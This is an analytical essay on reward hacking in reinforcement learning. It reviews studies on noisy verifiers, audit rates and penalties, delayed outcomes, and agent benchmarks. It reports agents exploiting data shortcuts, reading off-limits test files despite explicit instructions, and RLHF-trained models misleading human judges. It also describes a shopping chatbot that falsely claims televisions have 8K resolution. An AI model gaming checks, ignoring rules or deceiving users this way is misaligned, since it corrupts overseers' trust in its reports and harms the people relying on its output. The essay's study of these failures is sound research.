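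How often the verifier accepts a given trigger still matters. When it accepted "python" outputs only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy did not learn to exploit the trigger. Errors can be more harmful in combination. OLMo collapsed when the verifier both rejected English answers and accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly", although separately these errors had caused a delay and a plateau.

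### One-sided errors and occasional exact checks

The near-miss verifier is an even simpler case of a lower error rate doing more harm. In its usual form, it accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value. Egashira and colleagues halved this range by accepting near misses on one side only. Fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the trained policies did worse, especially OLMo. A policy that can't calculate exactly does best by aiming for the correct value when near misses count on both sides, but by aiming slightly too high when they count only above it.

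Using an exact verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into something closer to a delay. The same schedule barely slowed the "python" collapse, which the researchers could prevent only by using the exact verifier on every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer, which gave the policy nothing to learn from, so nearly all of the learning came from the exact steps.

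Checking a sum exactly costs nothing. If each check instead cost $86, as an expert review did in *GDPval*, checking 256 outputs on every second step of a 500-step run would cost $5.5 million.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other about noisy verifiers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems and tested it on another 90. The reward was mostly the share of unit tests that a program passed. Each time a problem came up, a new random draw determined whether the verifier would reverse every test result for all 16 of the policy's attempts.

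With a correct verifier, the average score late in training was 89.0 out of 100. Reversing 5–20% of groups lowered it by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2. These estimates are uncertain; with 20% reversed, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing 40% lowered the best score by 8 points, and reversing 50% lowered it by 30.

Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage still points the right way but shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its normal size. Reversing individual attempts or individual test results scrambles the comparisons within a group, and this lowered scores more. At a noise rate of 10%, the best scores with individual reversals were 0.85–0.86, compared with 0.89 when whole groups were reversed and 0.90 without noise, though Plesner and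 colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once or twice.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the effect of errors in the answer key. They began with a dataset from an earlier study, whose "incorrect" labels were supposedly wrong answers from a Qwen mathematics model. They found that 16.4% of these labels were correct, which had made training on wrong labels look less harmful than it was. They removed the correct labels and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics tests than a model trained on correct labels, and did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. When given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

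The studies differ most obviously in whether an error persists. If Plesner and colleagues' verifier misjudges a problem once, it will probably get it right next time, so correct programs earn more reward on average for every problem. A wrong answer key rejects the correct answer every time. For that problem the TPR is 0 and the FPR is the share of wrong answers that match the key, so J is negative even if its average over the whole dataset is positive. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were also the model's own mistakes, which made them easy to match. The model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

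Persistence also explains why corrections for random noise didn't help. Zhu and Kang tried one method that adjusts rewards for a known error rate. Even when given the true rate, it did no better than ordinary training.

But the papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. At a noise rate of 10%, Zhu and Kang's model lost an average of 1.5 points, which is within the range that Plesner and colleagues found. At 50%, Zhu and Kang's "destructive" noise did less damage. The modified training methods they tested lost between 3.1 and 7.3 points, compared with 30 for Plesner and colleagues' model. This makes sense because half of Zhu and Kang's problems still had a perfect answer key, while reversing half of all groups brings J to zero everywhere. The tasks and models differed, so the sizes of the losses are only loosely comparable.

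Both papers also contain evidence about errors that nobody added on purpose. Zhu and Kang had people check 600 examples from a popular dataset that pairs plain-English questions with database queries, and 62% of the reference queries needed correction. Five large models trained on the original queries scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Under the smaller judge, the policy's true score peaked early and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. This looks like overoptimization, but the result comes from a single run, and the researchers don't identify what the policy exploited.

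The effect of noise depends on the model as well as the kind of noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct labels with each model's most common wrong answer. Its Qwen models generalized well even when nearly all the labels were corrupted, while its Llama models earned high rewards in training and did worse on new problems. Zhu and Kang's objection may apply here, because an automatic verifier decided which answers were wrong, but it wouldn't explain why the two families responded so differently.

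### The wider pattern and its limits

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of the errors determines the kind of outcome, while their rate determines how severe it is. Random errors mostly delay learning. False positives that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that it can't trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. Gupta and Joshi apply this distinction to natural verifiers as well as to the artificial errors in controlled experiments.

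The hypothesis therefore needs to specify where the errors fall, as well as how much label noise there is. Two investment judges could have the same checking cost and resolution delay, and each give the wrong verdict on 13% of notes, but one might err at random while the other passes notes containing a phrase common in bad ones. Training on the first judge would probably be a little slow, while training on the second could destroy the policy. That second failure is adversarial only under the loose reading, which includes any learned exploitation.

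The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards, with a J of zero, still raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on a common test by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Researchers still disagree about the reason. The model may have seen the test before, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems after reading the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Zhu and Kang's tests included competitions held after their model's release, so prior exposure is less likely to explain their result.

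The survey found no training studies of verifiers for AI agents on long tasks. Those tasks give a policy many more ways to get incorrect work accepted than an arithmetic problem does, so the share of verifier errors it can learn to trigger may be quite different.

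## Checking cost and learned exploitation

The exact checker in the arithmetic experiments was free, but the claim about checking cost concerns tasks where a proper check is expensive. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Because a proper check is expensive, the developer does it rarely, does it in a hurry or replaces it with a cheap substitute.
2. The substitute accepts some bad outputs.
3. The policy produces one of these outputs at least occasionally.
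4. That output earns more than an honest attempt does on average, so training makes it more common.

Checking cost matters only at the start of this chain. The substitute for an expensive check might have no flaw that the policy can find, and exploiting a flaw it can find might still earn less reward than doing the task as intended.

### When exploiting pays

Suppose the investment company trains on 1,000 notes and has $1,000 to spend on expert reviews. A note earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and an honest note passes 60% of the time. An exploit, meaning a bad note that always fools the cheap check, earns 1 unless an expert reviews it, in which case it earns nothing. If experts review a random share *a* of the notes, then

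average reward for exploiting = 1 − a
average reward for honest work = 0.6

Exploiting pays when experts review fewer than 40% of the notes. At a price of *c* dollars per review, the budget covers 1,000/c notes, which falls below 40% once a review costs more than $2.50. At the $86 that an expert review cost in *GDPval*, the company could afford 11 reviews, and an exploit would earn 0.99 on average. In general,

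critical price = budget / [number of outputs × (1 − honest success rate)]

The same $5 check is therefore too expensive for this company. If its policy succeeded 90% of the time, the critical price would be $10 and the company could afford the check. A budget ten times larger would raise the critical price to $25. If the policy never writes an exploit, the price makes no difference.

An average success rate can also mislead. Suppose the policy succeeds on 95% of easy prompts and 25% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The average is still 60%, but exploiting becomes worthwhile on the hard prompts once a review costs more than $1.33. A company that relied on the average and paid $2 per review would think it was safe while its policy learned to cheat on the hard prompts.

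The company could save money by reviewing only notes that pass the cheap check. If the policy is honest, only 600 notes pass, and the critical price rises to $4.17. If the policy already exploits on every prompt, all 1,000 pass, and the critical price is $2.50 again. At $3 per review, training would not push an honest policy toward exploiting or an exploiting policy away from it, so the outcome would depend on where training began.

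### Why the training record is not enough

A company that can't afford many reviews can't count on finding exploits in its training logs instead. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that no method can guarantee finding them from the logs alone.

Suppose an AI judge accepts two kinds of note, A and B. In one possible world both kinds are good for clients, and in another B is bad. The judge gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so with the same random choices, training samples the same notes, assigns the same rewards and makes the same changes to the policy. The two training records are therefore identical, even if they include every network parameter. An alarm that uses only the training record must go off in both worlds or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

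Knowing that some accepted notes are bad doesn't help enough, because a third world, in which A is bad and B is good, would produce the same record. Any automatic correction that makes B rarer would remove good notes in that world and exploits in the world where B is the exploit.

These proofs are about guarantees that hold for every possible rule of correctness. A developer who knows that no honest note can promise a 40% gain can rule out some of those rules. Moya and colleagues accept that monitors may work when they have such knowledge, but the knowledge has to come from outside the record.

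An audit reveals whether an accepted output is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audited exploits to estimate which change to the network would make exploits more common, then change the network in the opposite direction. Before applying this change, they remove any part of it that would alter the overall acceptance rate. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output. Accepted outputs are either correct or exploits, so if the acceptance rate stays the same and exploits become rarer, correct outputs must become more common.

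Their theory also shows that an exploit can spread without earning more than a correct answer. In their simplest example, the policy has three possible outputs: a correct one, an exploit and one that the verifier rejects. Under idealized training, the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to correct outputs changes at the rate

(1 − acceptance rate) × (share of exploits − share of correct outputs)

When the verifier gives exploits and correct outputs the same reward, training widens the gap between them in favor of whichever is more common. For example, if 25% of outputs are exploits and 15% are correct, the gap grows in favor of exploits.

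Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace digits according to a rule, and the verifier checked only the end of the answer. Every prompt contained a misleading hint that the model could copy to pass the check, and earlier training had taught it both to solve the task and to copy. At the start, the verifier accepted 69.5% of the model's test answers, and 30.5% were correct. After ordinary RLVR, it accepted 99.4%, and 2.2% were correct.

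Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, using an average of 293 audits per run. Auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2% with 72 audits. A simpler correction, which pushed against exploits without protecting the acceptance rate, did about as well by the end, so the audits seem to matter more than the correction method. Audits in this experiment were free and always right, whereas a review by one expert would cost $86 and could be wrong.

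### How many audits, and of which outputs

The 40% threshold in the audit example assumes that a caught exploit earns zero reward. Moya and colleagues did more than withhold the reward, so their results don't contradict the threshold. If a caught exploit instead loses 1 point, the company needs to review only 20% of its notes, and the critical price doubles to $5.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, varied both the audits and the penalty. They used programming problems and arithmetic puzzles on which a policy could pass a weak test without solving the task. Training started from policies that already exploited the test in about a quarter of their outputs, and ran for 40 steps. The penalty in most runs put a caught exploit as far below a failed output as a pass was above it. These are the results on the programming problems:

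| Passing outputs audited | Which ones | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits in last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 53% |
| 33% | Random groups | Penalty | 36–52% |
| 33% | Groups with fewest passes | Penalty | Near 0% |
| 20% | Groups with fewest passes | Penalty | 0.1–0.3% |
| 10% | Groups with fewest passes | Penalty | 40–45% |
| 100% | All | Same as a failure | 1–21% |
| 100% | All | Penalty | Near 0% |

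Exploitation fell from widespread to almost none as coverage rose from 10% to 20%. Which outputs were checked mattered as much as how many. A passing output's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one of 16 to pass, but 0.56 if 12 pass. Catching a lone exploit therefore prevents much more reinforcement than catching one of twelve.

The audit example can explain why random audits failed. With this penalty and a third of passing outputs audited, exploiting still earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem where the policy's honest attempts succeed less than about a third of the time.

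The example can't account for the run in which the researchers caught every exploit and treated it as a failure. According to the example, exploits should disappear because they earn nothing. But if all the passing outputs in a group are exploits and the rest fail normally, every output in the group gets the same reward of zero. The policy then learns nothing from that group, so the exploits are not discouraged.

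Checking cost was low in these experiments, and Li and colleagues deliberately limited how often they ran the full check. Their results therefore show the effect of changing the audit rate while checking cost stays the same.

Some developers do audit during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a grader that sets the reward of confirmed exploits to zero. The developers also searched for exploits before training and used what they found to fix the training environments. The share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout training. This result is encouraging, but the figure includes only exploits that the audits confirmed, and the excerpted results include no run without the correction for comparison.

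### Hurried human judges

A developer can save money by giving people less time to check each output, rather than by having them check fewer outputs. The best-known evidence about this comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The rewards were automatic imitations of human judgment. People then evaluated outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

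Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. Where the models were wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% under one story reward, from 47% to 70% under another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. Models trained on true correctness instead misled people far less often.

This is at most indirect support for the claim. Wen and colleagues describe untimed expert judgments as too expensive for large-scale training, but they never varied the time limit, and the training rewards did not come from these hurried judges. One of the story rewards was modeled on the judgments of people who had worked without a time limit.

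The experiment also had more basic problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. A policy trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so the main thing left to learn is how to sound convincing.

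When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for one of the story rewards, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. But they had also switched to a newer model, which showed no reward hacking even when they reintroduced the cuts, although accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study, so the result for people is still unknown.

The original study therefore shows that people accepted more wrong answers after this training, but not that a shortage of time caused the increase. A follow-up could test this by training separate policies on verdicts from people given three, ten or sixty minutes per output. No later study seems to have done this. The newer experiments vary the number of audits, not the time spent on each.

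### Cheap AI judges

A cheap judge can produce a policy nearly as good as an expensive judge does. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on medical, legal and financial tasks, using various AI judges to decide whether each answer met a list of criteria. Three expensive models then scored the trained policies. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133 with one of these three models and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. Policies trained with Gemma averaged 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison.

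A rule that chose mainly by price captured 95% of the possible improvement on the finance tasks but only 46% on the full set of medical tasks. Agreement with the reference judges also didn't always reveal a bad judge in advance. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally well, but training with Gemma improved the policy while training with Qwen made it worse.

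These results count against the idea that a cheap substitute inevitably leads to exploitation, but they don't rule exploitation out. Plesner and colleagues didn't test specifically for it, and their reference judges were AI models that might share Gemma's weaknesses. They also couldn't afford to train a policy with a reference judge, so nobody knows how much better the $133 judge would have been for training.

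Another experiment suggests that whether a judge reasons before its verdict can matter more than its size. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason showed severe reward hacking, while one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason performed well according to the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues found roughly the reverse in creative writing, where judges that gave only a verdict produced the higher peaks. Neither result supports a simple rule that a bigger or more expensive judge is safer.

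### Agents that game cheap tests

Programming tests seem to contradict the claim outright. They cost almost nothing to run, yet AI agents often game them.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small machine learning projects. Each agent had to build a model that scored well on a public test set, and the data contained an optional shortcut that raised this score without improving predictions on new data. The agents exploited the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 least often (20.8%). Telling them to avoid such shortcuts lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

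Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, used 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. They left the solution and test files in a folder marked as off limits, and a monitor recorded whether an agent opened them. The rates for three of the five agents they tested show how much the effect of a warning can vary:

| Agent | No warning | General warning |
|---|---|---|
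| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the monitor can't detect exploits that the researchers didn't plant. All these agents predate autumn 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, which planted exploits in text-based games. Twelve models used them in an average of 17.2% of sessions. In three puzzle games, most models used the exploits more as the puzzles got harder. This fits the audit example, where a lower chance of honest success makes exploiting more attractive. In sessions of ten word games, models often played several before they discovered the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

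The same pattern appears in part of *BaitBench*. Exploitation fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because honest modeling is easier with more data. But agents exploited least (16.3%) on a task with no real pattern to find, and so no honest way to get a high score. Prasad and colleagues counted exploits narrowly on that task, which may explain some of the difference.

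These experiments measured how often already trained agents take a shortcut, but did not train them. The agents could have learned this tendency on quite different tasks with different checking costs, so the experiments are weaker evidence about the claim than Li and colleagues' training runs.

### Which check has to be expensive?

A defender of the claim can reply that the relevant cost is that of the full check, not of the test the agent games. Running a program's tests may cost a fraction of a cent, but finding out whether the program does what the user wanted, without cheating, can take an engineer an hour. On this view, programming is expensive to check, and the claim predicts the widespread gaming of programming tests.

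The reply is right about the definition of checking cost, which works fairly well for *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. The benchmark's monitor takes little effort to run only because the researchers knew what they had planted. Without the monitor, someone would have to read the agent's actions or have a model read them, and Roth and colleagues warn that both methods can be unreliable.

Checking cost doesn't explain the exploitation in *BaitBench*. The full check there calculates the same score on data the agent hasn't seen, which is also automatic and nearly free. Li and colleagues' full check was cheap too, yet without audits more than half of the outputs ended up as exploits. In both cases, the agents or policies could exploit because nobody used the full check to set their score. The same is true in the audit example. If the company reviews no notes, exploiting is worthwhile whether a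 review would have cost $86 or one cent.

Checking cost predicts exploitation only to the extent that it determines how much a developer checks. Better predictors should be the share of outputs that get a full check, how the developer chooses them, and the penalty for a caught exploit. If two developers have the same budget, the one whose outputs cost more to check will probably check less. But once researchers know that share and the penalty, it isn't clear that checking cost improves the prediction.

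Researchers also risk defining the full check after the fact. Whenever a policy finds an exploit, someone can say that a full check would have looked for it and would have had a high checking cost. To avoid this, researchers would have to write down what the check includes, and measure its checking cost, before training begins.

Even then, the checking cost may change during training. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were more complex and had fewer helper functions, which made them harder to follow. People spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds against 540), but their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Measuring the checking cost on the starting policy's outputs could therefore underestimate it for the trained policy's outputs.

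### Do any of these exploits count as strictly adversarial?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns "adversarial" in the loose sense, which includes any learned exploitation. Moya and colleagues' model copied a hint that it had already learned to copy, and Li and colleagues' policies repeated behavior that had earned reward, so neither result requires a policy with a goal of its own.

The agent benchmarks come closer, because the agents often showed awareness of their exploits. In *BaitBench*, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method in at least 88% of the runs where both AI judges found an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the forbidden files on 16.3% of tasks despite an explicit instruction not to read them. Under the same instruction, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one case that running the files might be allowed because the rule only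 mentioned reading.

But knowing about a proxy and getting around a rule don't show that an agent has a separate goal. These agents may have been trying to complete the task or get a high score, as instructed. Some also disclosed what they had done. After one task without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the test files and offered to start again without them.

An agent that gave up some of its score to get something else would be better evidence. Behaving well only when a full check seemed likely wouldn't be enough, because an agent pursuing only a high score would do the same.

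## Resolution delay and divergence outside observed outcomes

A company with a larger budget can buy more expert reviews of its investment notes, but it can't buy an early look at how a client's pension turns out. According to the claim about resolution delay, this wait leads to extremal failures. The argument has four steps:

1. The company can train its reward model only on notes with known outcomes. If outcomes take years, an older policy wrote those notes.
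2. Training moves the current policy toward notes unlike the old ones.
3. The reward model's scores are less reliable for the new notes, and training favors the notes that it overrates.
4. The outcomes that would correct these scores arrive after the policy has moved on again.

Steps 2 and 3 can happen however long the delay is. The delay matters in steps 1 and 4 because it limits how often the company can retrain its reward model on the results of a recent policy.

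### How delay enters the retraining formula

Gao and colleagues worked out what repeated retraining should achieve if every round follows their reinforcement learning curve, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers a distance of d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward. Adding up the k rounds gives

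gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The formula doesn't include delay, but k is roughly the training time divided by the delay. If the company trains for four years and outcomes take a year to resolve, it can fit in about four rounds. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5, and the policy moves a distance of 6 over the four years.

| Resolution delay | Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
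| 4 years | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 years | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 months | 8 | 0.75 | 6.9 |

With one round, the gold reward peaks at a distance of 2.7, so the policy ends up far past its best point. With four rounds, the peak is at 10.9, and the gold reward is still rising when training stops. In general, doubling the delay halves the peak distance.

However, the delay affects the formula only through the distance the policy travels between corrections, which is its speed multiplied by the delay. If outcomes take four years, the company could train at a quarter of the speed. The policy would again move 1.5 per round and reach 4.8, but only after 16 years. A longer delay therefore produces a worse policy only if the company doesn't slow training to match.

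Gao and colleagues assume for simplicity that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. They base the second assumption on how KL distance grew during their training runs, but it might not hold if later rounds push the policy in new directions. Four steps of 1.5 in a straight line end 6 from the starting point, but four steps at right angles to one another end only 3 from it.

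They also warn that the formula must fail when there are too many rounds. With a one-minute delay, the company in the example could fit in about two million rounds, and the formula would give a gold reward of 44. This happens because the curve's slope is infinite at the start, which makes very short rounds look far too productive.

### Experiments with repeated retraining

The most direct evidence on retraining comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million and reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled pairs of those answers. They trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

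Retraining reduced overoptimization but never eliminated it. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, although most methods improved little after the third. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL distance passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive at these distances in every version that restarted from the original policy.

Part of this improvement could come from having more labels rather than newer ones. The best version combined the data from all four rounds, so its last reward model was trained on four times as much data as its first. But two other versions kept the amount of data constant, one by using only the newest labels and the other by sampling from every round, and both still did much better at large distances than the first round had. This supports the idea that training a reward model on a recent policy's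 outputs improves it.

The results were much worse when each round continued from the previous round's policy. With sampled data, this version overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. When each round restarted from the original policy, it improved steadily with the same data. Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after so much training.

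If a company's policy has gone wrong by the time slow outcomes arrive, a corrected reward model may not be enough to repair it. The company would do better to keep the original policy and start again from it, though that wouldn't help clients who had already followed the bad advice.

The experiment is an imperfect test of the formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last and that adding rounds makes each one shorter. Wolf and colleagues kept every round at 6,000 steps, so an extra round added training, and their successful versions returned to the starting point each round. The milder falls in later rounds also suggest that β changes as the reward model's data improve. The gold model supplied its labels immediately, so the experiment shows the benefit of retraining but not the effect of waiting.

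### Waiting without extrapolating

There are settings in which a learner can wait a long time for results and lose very little. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options with unknown average payoffs. Its regret is the total amount by which it falls short of always choosing the best option. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that when each option's outcomes come from a fixed distribution,

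regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (shortfall × most results outstanding)

An option's shortfall is how much worse it is than the best option, on average. Suppose the company has two templates for its notes, one with a shortfall of 0.1 units per client, and every result arrives before the company has written another 200 notes. The delay then reduces the total value by at most 0.1 × 200 = 20 units, which is 0.02 per client for 1,000 clients and 0.00002 for a million.

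The proof uses a learner that keeps a separate queue of results for each option. When it needs a result that hasn't arrived, it repeats its current choice until one does. It therefore learns from the same kind of sequence as it would without a delay, but makes some extra choices while it waits.

Delay does more harm if outcomes can follow any pattern, including one chosen to mislead the learner. Joulani and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret for this case, and delay multiplies that limit instead of adding to it. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices, a constant delay of 99 choices makes the limit ten times as high.

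Neither result describes a language model very well. The company can try two templates thousands of times each, but a policy that writes freely hardly ever produces the same note twice. Training it requires a reward model that predicts the results of new notes from those of old ones, and these predictions can be wrong for notes unlike any in the reward model's training data. The learner in the simple bandit problem doesn't extrapolate this way, because results for one option give no information about another. So the theory doesn't refute the argument about delay, but it does show that delay causes an extremal failure only when combined with something else, such as extrapolation.

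### When bad news and good news arrive at different times

The bandit result with the small penalty also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, a condition many real outcomes don't meet. The delay can differ between templates, but within a template, good results can't systematically arrive sooner than bad ones.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had to deal with this problem when they collected questions from the prediction market Polymarket for *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. Some questions are about whether an event will happen before a deadline. These can resolve "yes" at any time, but they usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline passes. Suppose there are 1,000 such questions with a three-year deadline, and 300 of the events happen, spread evenly over the three years. After one year, 100 questions have resolved, all of them "yes".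 A forecaster trained on these would learn to expect almost everything to happen. For their test set, Turtel and colleagues used only questions whose original closing date had already passed.

Investments have the same problem. A bond can default in any year, but it can prove sound only when it matures. If the company trains its reward model only on bonds that have resolved so far, the data will contain too many defaults and the model will become too cautious. The delay causes this error, but the error isn't extremal, because it affects ordinary notes from the first day of training, even if the policy never changes. It also wouldn't show up as disagreement between judges, since everyone agrees on which bonds have defaulted.

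### Early stand-ins and the surrogate paradox

Few developers would wait decades for an outcome. They are more likely to train on an early measurement that usually correlates with it, such as a fund's return after one year. The delay then leads them to use a different proxy, which can fail in a different way.

Medical researchers face the same choice. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on the difficulty of finding such measurements, explains that long trials can slow progress because scientists must wait to learn how to improve a treatment. They therefore look for surrogate endpoints, which are outcomes they can measure soon after treatment and use to predict its effect on the outcome they care about.

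Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are at greater risk of sudden death, so doctors hoped that suppressing the beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

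*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox. The paradox has three parts: the treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This is possible because a treatment can affect the outcome without going through the surrogate:

total effect = effect through the surrogate + effect by other routes

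If suppressing the extra beats saved one patient in 100, the two drugs must have killed 5.7 in 100 by other routes, because they raised deaths by 4.7 in 100 overall.

The trial didn't establish how the drugs killed people, but the failure looks more causal than extremal. A low number of extra beats isn't an extreme value, and the drugs had suppressed the beats in every patient in the comparison. The mistake was to assume that improving the proxy would also improve the goal. Only the deaths revealed this mistake, and more frequent heart recordings wouldn't have corrected it because they would have kept showing that the drugs suppressed the beats.

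The investment company could make the same mistake. Funds with good one-year returns may do better over 30 years because their managers are skilled. But a policy rewarded for one-year returns can raise those returns by advising the client to invest borrowed money, which adds no skill and may ruin the client in a crash. In that case, the long delay would have led to a causal Goodhart failure.

### Feedback before and after the purchase

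An experiment with language models shows how badly an early stand-in can fail. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised simulated shoppers choosing between three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper's utility was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if their purchase didn't meet their requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

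Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on ratings that shoppers gave straight after the conversation. For another version, a larger language model first simulated what happened after the purchase, and the shopper rated the chatbot with this partial hindsight. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained by reinforcement learning:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
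|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The first chatbot learned to exaggerate. When a shopper needed 8K resolution and none of the three televisions had it, the first chatbot claimed that two did, while the second told the truth.

Two hundred people then talked to similar chatbots, built with a newer model and a different training method. Immediate ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. After people learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. With the first chatbot, 64% of people regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the second.

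This is strong evidence against rating advice before anyone knows how it turned out, but weak evidence for the claim about delay. The simulated outcomes were available at once, so the experiment varied what the rater knew, not how long the result took. The failure also doesn't look extremal, because with immediate feedback true utility declined steadily through training instead of rising first. A false claim about a television's resolution raises the shopper's satisfaction without getting them a better television, so the failure is causal and, on the loose reading, also adversarial.

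The experiment suggests that simulating the outcome could get around long delays. A less accurate simulation, run by the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, still worked fairly well, with true utility reaching 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in a simulation do less harm than a shopper's errors, because the chatbot's answers can't influence the simulation.

But it is much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than to simulate 50 years of someone's pension. A simulator for pensions would have to learn from past outcomes, so, like a reward model, it could be unreliable for new kinds of advice.

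Their theory also gives a limit on how much a shorter wait can miss. Suppose a client gives each year 5% less weight than the year before. If the company observes only the first m years, the share of the total weight that it misses is

share missed = 0.95ᵐ

This limit is 77% after five years and 8% after fifty. It is a worst case, since the early years may predict the later ones well. The company can still use the limit to see how much it is relying on that prediction.

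### Old outcomes that can score new outputs

Sometimes the company doesn't have to wait at all, because the outcome has already happened. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions that had already resolved. For each one, they picked a date while the question was still open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability p, and its reward was

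reward = −(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average of (p − y)² is called the Brier score. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model saw each question once, in date order, because repeating questions let it memorize the answers.

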